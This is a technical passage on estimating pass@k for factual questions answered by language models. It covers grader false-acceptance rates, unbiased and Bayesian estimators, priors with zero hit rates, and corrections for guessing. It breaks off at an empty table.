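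The questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* need a different rule because each has at least two verified answers. For example, sources disagree on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer may give both dates, but it gets no credit if it also endorses a wrong one. A grader whose gold answer had only one of these dates would reject the other, however often the model gave it.

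### How false acceptances add up

Suppose the grader wrongly accepts each wrong answer with probability e, independently of the others. A question with no correct answer among its k samples then passes with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k.

At e = 0.001, this is 10% for k = 100 and 63% for k = 1,000. At k = 1,000, a grader that accepts only one wrong answer in a thousand would pass most questions for which the model never produced a correct answer.

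This is the formula for pass@k with e in place of p, so the number of accepted answers alone cannot distinguish a hit rate of 0.001 from a false-acceptance rate of 0.001. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the case in which both are present. If the grader accepts correct answers with probability t, it accepts any one sample with probability tp + e(1 − p), and the expected share of accepted answers that are correct is

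tp / (tp + e(1 − p)).

With t = 1 and e = 0.001, 98% of the accepted answers are correct for a fact with p = 0.05, but only half are for a fact with p = 0.001. Since k does not appear in the expression, drawing more samples produces more accepted answers but does not raise the share that are correct. Stricter criteria are much less affected by grading errors. Reaching a majority of eight samples through grading errors alone would take at least five false acceptances, which is very unlikely if they are independent.

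But grading errors are not independent. A grader tends to mark identical answers alike, so the number of distinct wrong answers, d, matters more than k. If the grader marks each distinct answer once, the chance of a false pass is 1 − (1 − e)^d. At e = 0.001, a model that gives five different wrong answers in 1,000 samples has a 0.5% chance of passing, while one that gives 600 has a 45% chance. The risk is therefore greatest when the model's guesses vary widely, as they may well do when it does not know the fact. Raising the temperature also tends to increase d, so some of the resulting gain in coverage may be grading error.

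Grading every copy separately can bring the problem back, because a language-model grader that samples its output may give the same string different marks. If one wrong answer appears 900 times and the grader accepts it with probability 0.001 each time, the chance of at least one acceptance is 59%, compared with 0.1% if it grades the answer once.

A second opinion helps less than one might expect, because judges can share mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of several calls to one judge removes occasional slips but reinforces consistent mistakes. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of five calls accepts it only 0.9% of the time. If the judge accepts it 70% of the time, however, the majority accepts it 84% of the time.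 Comparing a name with a gold answer is easier than checking mathematics, so graders of facts may share fewer mistakes, but agreement between two of them is still not independent confirmation.

### The precedent from code

Programming benchmarks had this problem first. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced EvalPlus to test solutions to the Codex paper's 164 problems more thoroughly. They had ChatGPT write about 30 test inputs per problem, generated many more by altering those, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. The new inputs raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.

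Almost every pass@k score fell. Across 26 models, the largest relative drops were 19.3% at k = 1, 24.9% at k = 10 and 28.9% at k = 100. The gap did not widen with k for every model, though:

| Model | pass@1, original → extended tests | pass@100, original → extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 18.4% → 15.1% | 66.8% → 55.8% |
| StarCoder-15B | 32.2% → 27.8% | 84.2% → 75.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.0% → 43.1% | 95.0% → 89.4% |

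CodeLlama-34B lost 8.9 points at k = 1 but only 5.6 at k = 100. With 100 attempts it usually wrote at least one program that passed the extended tests, and false acceptances change pass@k only on problems with no correct sample. A weaker model has more of those problems.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep sampling until a program passes the original tests, and used the extended tests to check whether that program was correct. False positives became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt was a fresh draw. This happens because easy problems pass within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The same reasoning suggests that the first accepted answer to a factual question deserves more suspicion if it is the 700th sample than if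 it is the third.

The reference answer can also be wrong, and comparing answers more carefully does not correct for that. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164 original reference solutions. One of them, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

### What audits of factual graders found

The most informative audit is in *Inside-Out*. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a random selection of 1,000 would have contained only about 16 correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues instead selected 1,080 answers that differed from the gold answer, half accepted by the grader and half rejected, and labelled them by hand. They then weighted the results by the true size of each group.

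Of the 135 accepted answers checked for the spouse questions, 129 were correct. At that rate, the full set of 2,887 accepted answers would include about 130 false acceptances, out of some 311,000 wrong answers, so e = 0.04%. The three models produced more than a million samples for these questions, so the counts apparently include each distinct string only once, which makes e a rate per distinct wrong answer. The rates for the other relations can be estimated from the published accuracy figures because the audit found no false rejections. The last column assumes independent errors.

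| Relation | Correct answers found by exact match | Share of the language model's acceptances that were correct | Wrong answers accepted (e) | Chance of a false pass with 100 distinct wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 20% | 96% | 0.04% | 4% |
| Author | 35% | 94% | 0.08% | 8% |
| Manufacturer | 19% | 91% | 0.25% | 22% |
| Record label | 40% | 100% | none found | none found |

So e = 0.001 is a realistic value for a carefully designed grader. Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging this risk. The language model's accuracy was above 99.7% on every relation, including manufacturers, and exact match was above 98% accurate even though it missed most of the correct answers.

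The audit provides weaker evidence about false rejections. Gekhman and colleagues found none among the 540 rejected answers they checked, and they think the true number is close to zero. But that result is also compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 0.55% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, about 1,700 of the 311,000 rejected spouse answers would be correct, compared with about 3,400 correct answers found.

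Yang and colleagues compared their grader, Qwen2.5-72B, with human labels on 200 answers, half from before reinforcement learning and half from after. The grader agreed with the humans on 92% of the answers and accepted none of the 80 that they rejected. With only 80 rejected answers, however, the false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 3.7%. If e were 1%, an audit of this size would find no false acceptances 45% of the time, but a question with 128 distinct wrong answers would pass 72% of the time. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would require about 3,000 wrong answers with no false acceptances.

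In all 16 disagreements, the grader rejected a correct answer. It rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before training and 5 of the 64 from after, so accuracy rose by 14 points under its grading and by 8 under human grading. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to grade. If so, part of a measured improvement can come from easier grading, though 100 answers per stage are too few to establish this.

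To check the grading on WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, and the researchers read through the disagreements. In one, the gold answer was 159.2 million iPhones and the model had answered "Approximately 160 million", which Gemini accepted and GPT-5 did not. This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both graders make, but isolated mistakes have fairly little effect under the majority criterion used for WikiProfile.

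In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, agreement between the language-model grader and human annotators was between 90% and 93%. The grader gave full credit more often than the humans did for all four models checked, by 1.4 percentage points on average, so a language-model grader can also be too lenient.

### A grading procedure

For an any-of-k test, these steps keep the number of grading decisions down and direct human effort to the ones that matter:

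1. Standardise capitals, punctuation and spacing, then merge identical answers and record how often each occurred. Some duplicates will remain, because models sometimes add explanations. One answer in *Inside-Out* was "Helen. This answer relates to the Greek mythology context."
2. Accept exact matches to the gold answer or a listed alias automatically.
3. Have the language model grade each remaining distinct string once, with separate labels for partial answers, refusals and faulty gold answers. Apply each mark to all copies of the string.
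4. Recheck by hand every question that passes on one or two hits, since a single false acceptance could have decided the result. Also check any accepted string that makes up a large share of the samples without matching the gold answer. A mistake there turns many misses into hits at once, which could also mislead a majority or threshold criterion.
5. For questions that fail, look through the rejected strings that share a word with the gold answer. Rechecking only the passes can lower coverage but never raise it.
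6. Audit random samples of accepted and rejected strings separately. Report how many wrong answers the audit covered and how many of them the grader had accepted, as well as pass@k before and after the corrections.

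## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

After grading, a researcher knows how many samples were drawn for each question (n) and how many of them were correct (c). The hit rate p is still unknown, so the researcher has to estimate pass@k from n and c. One way is to draw exactly k samples and check whether any is correct, as Kulal and colleagues did for programs. This estimate is right on average, but each question contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100 and devised an estimator that uses all of them.

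### The unbiased estimator

Suppose 1 of 20 samples is correct and k is 10. If someone picks 10 of the 20 at random, the correct one has a 10 in 20 chance of being among them, so the estimate of pass@10 is 0.50.

In general, let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong answers. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one correct answer:

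1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If only one sample is correct (c = 1), the ratio is (n − k)/n, so the estimate is k/n. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group of k samples includes a correct one, so the estimate is 1.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any particular group of k samples, such as the first k, consists of independent samples, so the chance that at least one is correct is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all groups of k, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k, which makes it unbiased. The groups overlap, but the expected value of an average does not depend on whether its parts are independent.

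Chen and colleagues prove the same result algebraically. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the ratio C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is

Σ_{i=0}^{n−k} [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i (1 − p)^(n−i).

Since C(n − i, k) · C(n, i) = C(n, k) · C(n − k, i), this equals

(1 − p)^k · Σ_{i=0}^{n−k} C(n − k, i) · p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i) = (1 − p)^k.

The last sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k draws, so it is 1.

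The formula is awkward to compute as written. C(2000, 1000) is about 10^600, while ordinary floating-point numbers stop near 10^308. Cancelling the common factors leaves a product of c terms, each between 0 and 1 when at least k samples are wrong:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = Π_{i=n−c+1}^{n} (1 − k/i).

For n = 20, c = 2 and k = 10, the product is (1 − 10/19)(1 − 10/20) = 0.237, and the estimate is 0.763.

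### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

Estimating p by c/n and putting that into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For 1 correct sample in 20 and k = 10, this plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, compared with 0.50 from the unbiased estimator. The plug-in estimate is lower because it is equivalent to drawing the k samples from the pool of n with replacement. The same wrong sample can then be drawn several times, and a repeat does not add a new chance of success.

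The plug-in estimate is too low on average because (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x. When c/n varies around p, the average of (1 − c/n)^k is higher than (1 − p)^k, so the average estimate is lower than the true pass@k. The table shows this for a fact with p = 0.05, whose true pass@10 is 0.401.

| Correct samples out of 20 | Chance of this count | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
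| 0 | 35.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 0.96 or more | 0.89 or more |
| Average | | 0.401 | 0.336 |

With one correct sample (c = 1), the plug-in estimate happens to equal the true pass@k for this fact. The plug-in estimator is still biased, because both estimators give zero in 36% of experiments, and the unbiased estimator has to offset those zeros by overestimating pass@k when c = 1.

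The bias shrinks as n grows. For the same fact, the plug-in estimate of pass@10 averages 28% with 10 samples, 34% with 20 and 39% with 100, so a model can seem to know more simply because it has more samples. Chen and colleagues make the same point and find that the bias does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. The plug-in estimate is particularly misleading for comparing models that have different numbers of samples per question.

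### Limits of the unbiased estimator

If no sample is correct, the estimate is 0 for every k, although n incorrect samples only put an upper limit on p. If n = k, the estimate for a single fact is 1 when any sample is correct and 0 otherwise.

Even with n = 2k, the estimate for a single fact can be far from the true value. In the table, the true value is 0.40, but the only possible estimates are 0, 0.50 and values of 0.76 or more. The errors largely cancel when the estimates are averaged over many questions, so the average is a good estimate of coverage, but the individual estimates are still unsuitable for sorting facts into known and unknown.

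The estimator is also undefined for k greater than n. No unbiased estimator exists in that case, because the expected value of any function of c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. Estimating pass@1,000 from 100 samples therefore requires an assumption about how hit rates are distributed.

The estimator is also unbiased only if the n samples are independent and come from one fixed setting. If the samples come from several prompts, pooling them gives roughly the right pass@k for someone who changes the prompt at random before each sample. To estimate pass@k for someone who picks one prompt and draws all k samples from it, the researcher should compute the estimate separately for each prompt and then average the results.

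The number of samples must also be fixed in advance. Stopping at the first correct answer settles the any-of-k result, but using the number of samples drawn as n then overestimates the hit rate. If p = 0.05, the estimate averages 0.16.

Coverage is the average of pass@k over the facts, which can differ greatly from pass@k computed from the average hit rate. Suppose half the facts have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0.001. Coverage at k = 10 is about 50%, since nearly all of the first half pass and nearly all of the second half fail. Averaging the hit rates first gives 0.30, and putting that into the formula gives 97%.

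### How many samples to draw

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance of the estimator for one question. In its more readable form, it is

Σ_{r=1}^{k} w_r · [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], where w_r = C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k).

The weight w_r is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k samples have exactly r samples in common. Such a pair contains 2k − r different samples, and (1 − p)^(2k−r) is the chance that all of them are wrong. The more the groups overlap, the less independent evidence they provide. At k = 1 the variance is p(1 − p)/n, and at k = n it is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n).

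The table below shows how the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls for the fact with p = 0.05 and k = 10. The last column is for the average over 1,000 questions with this hit rate.

| Samples n | Standard deviation, one question | Standard error, average of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.4 points |
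| 200 | 0.10 | 0.3 points |

*QuestA* (2025), which trains models on mathematics problems with added hints, follows the rule n ≥ 2k, and the Codex experiments also satisfy it. This seems a sensible minimum for estimating coverage over many questions. It removes about a third of the sampling error in the table, and further reductions require progressively more samples.

Estimating pass@k for a single fact takes many more samples. When n is much larger than k, the variance of the estimate is approximately k² · p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) obtain this result for the plug-in estimate in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The variance is largest at p = 1/(2k), where the standard deviation is about 0.43 · √(k/n). The fact in the table is this worst case for k = 10. Keeping the standard deviation to 0.1 or less for any p requires n to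 be about 18 times k, or 1,800 samples for pass@100.

Researchers usually estimate the variance of the estimate by substituting c/n for p. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the resulting standard error is zero when all the samples are wrong or all are right. Error bars calculated this way will therefore tend to be too narrow on a hard set of questions, where many have no correct sample.

Drawing more samples per question also cannot make up for having few questions if the aim is to generalize to other facts of the same kind. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the success rate was 0.073 when they accounted for differences between tasks, but 0.025 when they treated the 400 attempts as separate tasks. The same limit applies to coverage. If the true pass@k varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over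 1,000 randomly selected questions has a standard error of at least 1.3 percentage points, however many samples the researcher draws per question. Beyond n = 2k, adding questions will often be a better use of the budget.

### Bayesian estimates of p

A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before sampling, and updates it with the counts. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. After c correct samples out of n, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(α + c, β + n − c). If p follows Beta(a, b), the expected value of pass@k is

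1 − Π_{j=0}^{k−1} (b + j) / (a + b + j).

This formula works for any k, including values above n. *Position* (2025), a paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova on small benchmarks, notes that the posterior for p also gives error bars for pass@k on a single question.

In *Don't Pass@k*, published at ICLR 2026, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing pass@k with a method that starts from a uniform prior, in which α = β = 1 and every value of p is equally plausible. The posterior mean of p is then μ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), and the posterior variance is μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3). They average the means over all questions and rank models by the result. This always gives the same ranking as average accuracy, but it also provides an interval for each model.

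They tested it with 11 models on four mathematics competitions, counting how many trials per problem each method needed before its ranking matched a reference ranking from 80 trials. On two of the competitions, the Bayesian method needed about 44 and 27 trials on average, and pass@k needed about 70 and 49. On the other two, pass@k often failed to reach the reference ranking. But the reference was the Bayesian method's own ranking, which is the ranking by average accuracy. Pass@k measures something else, so it may rank models differently even with unlimited samples. The experiment is a good argument for reporting average accuracy when comparing models, but it does not help much in deciding which facts a model can produce.

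A uniform prior is a poor choice for that purpose. With no correct answers in n samples, it gives an expected pass@k of k/(n + k + 1). After 20 misses, the estimate of pass@10 is 32%, and after 1,000 misses, the estimate of pass@1,000 is 50%. Under this prior, a hit rate between 0.9 and 1 is as likely as one between 0 and 0.1, which is unrealistic for a set of obscure facts.

### Learning the prior from the other questions

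The other questions in the set are better evidence of which hit rates are plausible. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues fit the prior to the counts from all tasks and then use it to estimate pass@k. They call this empirical Bayes. Iyengar uses the same approach to estimate each task's difficulty from a pilot sample.

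Suppose the fitted prior is Beta(0.1, 1). The average hit rate is then 9%, and half of the facts have a p below 0.001. After 20 misses, the estimate of pass@10 for a single fact is 4%, which is much more believable than 32%. However, the estimate also depends on which other facts the researcher included, because a fact with no hits gets a higher estimate if the model does well on the rest of the set.

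Kazdan and colleagues use a fitted beta distribution to predict coverage at a k far beyond the number of samples per question. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable and put them into the formula above. A common alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k and extend it, but this treats estimates from the same samples as independent and can predict coverage above 100%.

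They also distribute the samples unevenly. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest correct answers so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. Coverage at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, so more samples on an easy one help little. Because the number of samples per problem then depends on the results, the unbiased estimator no longer applies, but the beta fit is still valid.

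Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem in programming, mathematics and getting models to comply with harmful requests. Their predictions were the closest to the true coverage across models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 samples in total, the typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for an earlier way of fitting a beta distribution. However, they drew the simulated hit rates from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution, so the method's assumption was exactly true.

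A single beta distribution may be too simple for real facts, which could include one large group that the model nearly always gets right and another that it nearly always gets wrong. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions. If component h has weight w_h and parameters α_h and β_h, coverage at k is

1 − Σ_h w_h · Π_{j=0}^{k−1} (β_h + j) / (α_h + β_h + j).

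They tested the mixture on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded trials per task. From five of the 80 trials, they predicted results at k = 60 with errors of 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the collection, compared with 12.9 to 14.8 for the plug-in method. These errors are averaged over two measures, the probability that all 60 answers are correct and the mean of pass@1 to pass@60, so they are not errors for pass@60 itself.

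The second measure is much closer to pass@k, and the gains on it were less uniform. Across all cases where k exceeded the number of trials, the error fell from 3.2 to 2.2 points and from 2.4 to 2.1 points on the two collections of competition mathematics, which have 30 to 53 problems per test. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, it fell from 4.6 to 0.4 points. A large set of factual questions is similar in size to this third collection, but the graduate-level questions are multiple-choice, so a guess has a fair chance of success and very low hit rates are probably rarer. With five trials, the fitting procedure always chose a single beta distribution for the graduate-level questions, so the largest gain did not come from the mixture.

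When n is at least k, Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimator, which had lower errors than the mixture on all three collections. The mixture's intervals are wide when there are few problems, at 25 to 30 points for 30 problems with five trials each.

### Facts with a hit rate of zero

Predictions at large k depend heavily on whether some facts have p = 0. Under a beta distribution, no fact has a hit rate of exactly zero, so predicted coverage always approaches 100% as k grows. With Beta(0.1, 1), predicted coverage is 40% at k = 100, 52% at k = 1,000 and 76% at k = 1,000,000. Truncation can make p exactly zero. Without truncation, a model assigns some probability to every string of tokens, but a p of 10^−12 is effectively zero.

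| Method | Assumption about p = 0 |
|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator (Chen and colleagues) | None, but the estimate after n misses is 0 |
| Uniform prior (Hariri and colleagues) | No fact has p = 0, and values near 0 are no more common than others |
| Fitted beta (Kazdan and colleagues) | No fact has p = 0, but many can be close to it |
| Beta mixture (Tironi and colleagues) | No fact has p = 0, but one component can be concentrated near it |
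| Zero-inflated beta (Verine and colleagues, Iyengar) | A fraction π of the facts has p = 0, and the data determine π |

Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which half the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible. True coverage levels off at 50%, but with the same number of samples for every problem, their fitted beta distribution predicts more because it does not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Giving the hard problems more samples reduces the error. They also tried a zero-inflated beta. Verine and colleagues report that zero inflation was particularly informative in a setting where many tasks had hit rates close to zero.

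A zero-inflated model gives the probability that p = 0 after n misses. Suppose 30% of facts have p = 0 (π = 0.3). If the hit rates of the other facts are uniformly distributed, 20 misses raise the probability that p = 0 from 30% to 90%. If they follow Beta(0.1, 1), the probability rises only to 38%, because the model would also miss 70% of those other facts 20 times in a row. The second distribution seems closer to what we would see in a set of obscure facts.

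Small samples give almost no information about whether p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is zero or just very small. A fact with p = 0.0001 has a 0.2% chance of producing a hit in 20 samples, so 20 samples will almost never distinguish it from a fact with p = 0. At k = 10,000, however, its pass@k is 63%. Any prediction of coverage at such a large k therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution of p near zero.

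### Computing p from token probabilities

With an open-weight model, a researcher can often calculate p directly instead of estimating it from samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a model that assigns labels to images. The model outputs the probability p of the correct label, so 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the exact pass@k.

The probability of a factual answer is harder to calculate because the researcher has to add up the probabilities of many correct wordings. Each probability must include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the probability of "Volvo" would include that of "Volvo Buses", and the sum would count the longer answer twice. The calculation must also use the same temperature and truncation as the sampling it replaces.

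Nobody can list every acceptable wording, so the sum is a lower limit on p. Scoring only the gold answer can miss nearly all of p, as it would for the Volvo B58. A practical approach is to draw some samples, grade each distinct answer and compute its probability. The total probability of the correct answers is then a lower limit on p, and one minus the total for the wrong answers is an upper limit. If these totals are 0.012 and 0.90, p is between 0.012 and 0.10, assuming the grading is right.

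This method can measure hit rates far too small for sampling to detect. It does not work for a model that reasons before it answers, because p is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* says the exact calculation is possible for images partly because there is no such hidden reasoning, and it uses the unbiased estimator elsewhere.

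### Hits@k

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses token probabilities to calculate Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most probable tokens. Here k is a number of tokens, and the model draws no samples. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model stores much more knowledge than its answers express.

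Hits@k depends on the correct token's rank, whereas pass@k depends on the probability of sampling a correct answer. If the correct token ranks fifth and has a probability of 0.001, the question counts as a success under Hits@5, but five samples would include that token only about 0.5% of the time. A highly ranked token is also weak evidence that a model can give the whole answer, since a model asked for an author may rank "John" highly without being able to produce the surname.

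The matching rule is a more serious problem. Many answers are several tokens long, so Tao and colleagues count a token as correct if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the gold answer. By that rule, "the" matches "Netherlands". With 100 tokens to check, such false matches must be common.

Two of the results look suspicious because a measure that often counts accidental matches could produce them. At k = 100, Llama 3 8B scored 90.5% for the most popular DBpedia entities and 87.1% for the least popular, although its accuracy under greedy decoding fell by about half, from 9.8% to 5.1%. On questions about the most popular books, it scored 67.8%, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 44.2%. Tao and colleagues infer that popularity affects storage less than it affects expression, and that larger models do not necessarily store more knowledge.

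In a more direct test, they used a prompt that allowed the model to answer "unsure", then blocked the tokens for that response to see whether a correct answer would replace it. For the most popular DBpedia entities, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6% and Llama 3 70B's from 11.2% to 23.0%. So some "unsure" responses had taken the place of correct answers, but far fewer than one would expect from a Hits@100 of about 90%.

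## Correcting for guessing when few answers are possible

An unbiased estimate of pass@k can still be a poor measure of knowledge, because a model that knows nothing about a fact will sometimes guess the right answer. How often this happens depends on k and on how many answers are plausible.

### What ignorance scores

Suppose a question has m plausible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and a guesser picks one at random each time. The hit rate is then 1/m, so by the formula for pass@k, k independent guesses include the correct answer with probability

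1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

A guesser who never repeats an answer does better, because k different answers cover k of the m possibilities. The probability of success is then k/m, or 1 once k reaches m.

The table compares the two strategies for yes/no questions (m = 2), a relation with 30 plausible answers (m = 30), and questions whose answer is a country (m = 195, the 193 United Nations members and two observer states).

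| Plausible answers | Strategy | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Random guesses | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 2 | Different answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | Random guesses | 29% | 97% | ~100% |
| 30 | Different answers | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 195 | Random guesses | 5.0% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 195 | Different answers | 5.1% | 51% | 100% |

How much a hit says about knowledge also depends on how many facts the model knows. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) works this out for multiple-choice tests with a simple assumption: the model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess succeeds with probability G, the model gets K + (1 − K)G of the questions right, and the share of those successes that come from knowledge is

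K / (K + (1 − K)G).

The paper applies this to single answers, where G is one divided by the number of options. The same algebra works for k samples if G is the guesser's pass@k and the model always gets a hit on facts it knows. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers to a set of country questions. A hit then comes from knowledge 90% of the time at k = 10, 52% at k = 100 and 30% at k = 1,000. At k = 1,000, a hit is practically no evidence that the model knows the answer, because the probability was already 30% before any sampling.

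### Why answer spaces are smaller than they look

Guessing can succeed much more often than the table suggests, because some answers are far more common than others. Suppose one country is the answer to 30% of the questions, a second to 15% and a third to 10%, while the other 192 share the remaining 45% equally. A single guess drawn in these proportions is right 12% of the time, about as often as a random choice among eight equally common countries. Ten guesses that name the three common countries and any seven others include the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 5% if all countries were equally common.

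Older benchmarks were about as skewed. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts from 41 relations. On average, the five most common answers in a relation covered 48% of its facts. They then built a second set with the same relations, in which every answer to a relation was equally common, so the top five covered 8%. BERT, an early language model, filled in 30% of the blanks correctly on LAMA and 16% on the balanced set. Its predictions were nearly as concentrated on the balanced set, where the five answers it gave most often for each relation made up 52% of its predictions, compared with 58% on LAMA.

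Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving BERT with prompts such as a blank followed by "was born in". In more than half of the relations, the resulting answer distribution correlated above 0.6 with the one BERT produced when the subjects were included. Current models know far more than BERT, but they could still guess in this way when they don't know a fact.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found similar behaviour in larger models, up to GPT-3. In relations with few possible answers, the models often gave the most common one, such as "red" when asked for a colour. The paper also compared accuracy with the subject's popularity, measured by how many people read its Wikipedia page. On questions asking for a film's director, accuracy rose with popularity, as expected if the models were recalling facts they had seen often in training. On questions asking for a country, accuracy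 was high but did not rise with popularity, which suggests that the models were relying on clues in the question.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. They distinguish such heuristics from recall of the fact and from pure guesswork, in which the answer changes when the question is reworded. To collect examples of heuristics, they asked about people with computer-generated names, about whom a model cannot have learned anything. For 1,868 invented facts, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, still had the same answer among its top three under at least five wordings of the question.

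A guess based on a name could also pass stricter criteria, such as a majority test or SliCK's ten prompts, because it can have a high hit rate and survive rewording. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of them.

A tolerance makes numerical answers easier to guess, even when the question looks open-ended. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) accepts anything from 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of triphosgene. If every whole number from 1 to 400 were plausible, four of them would count as correct, which is equivalent to m = 100. A hundred random guesses would then include at least one correct answer 63% of the time.

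### "Journalist" and the WeaklyKnown facts

In SliCK, a fact is WeaklyKnown if the model gets it right only in sampling. One example is Scott McGrew's occupation, which is journalist. A model that guessed at occupations and answered "Journalist" 3% of the time would have a 99% chance of giving that answer at least once in 160 independent samples. SliCK's low sampling temperature may make the less common occupations come up less often than this, but a correct sample is still very weak evidence that the model knows McGrew's occupation.

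The examples in SliCK's prompts also make guessing easier. Cao and colleagues found that such examples mainly helped BERT recognise what type of answer to give. Among answers of the right type, the correct one moved up or down the ranking more or less at random. An example about a film director therefore shows the model that the answer should be an occupation, which rules out most wrong answers even if the model knows nothing about the person in the question.

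Gekhman and colleagues publish counts for each relation, which allow a rough check on how much guessing contributes. Among facts in the training split that greedy decoding never got right, sampling produced at least one correct answer for 47% in the four relations that are easy to guess (music genre, capital, and two about countries) and 31% in the other eight. Guessing would produce such a gap, although the model may also have more partial knowledge about countries. For spouses the figure was 25%, and guessing is unlikely to explain most of those correct answers because a random name would almost never be right.

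### "Keep Guessing?"

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024; Findings of NAACL 2025) tested how much of the benefit of repeated sampling a guesser could match. Its baseline, enumeration, guesses the same k answers for every test question, using the k most frequent answers in the dataset's training split. Enumeration's coverage at k is the share of test questions whose correct answer is among those k.

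They used 128 questions from each of two datasets, MATH and EntityQuestions, and up to 1,000 samples per question. For MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems with short final answers, they reused samples from an earlier experiment with the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models. For EntityQuestions, they made a separate list for each of the 24 relations and sampled from two Gemini and two Gemma 2 models at T = 0.7, with five examples from the same relation in each prompt.

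Answers to MATH problems are easy to guess. The ten most frequent in the training split are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10, and 85 of the top 100 are whole numbers. Up to about k = 100, counting upwards from 1 worked nearly as well as using the list of most frequent answers. With 1,000 answers, enumeration covered 73% of the test problems.

Yona and colleagues suspected that a model either knows an answer and produces it within a few samples, or can do little better than guess. To test this, they combined the two methods by taking the first M answers from the model and the other k − M from the top of the list. The table shows the results on MATH for M = 10.

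| Model | k | Model samples only | Ten samples, then enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
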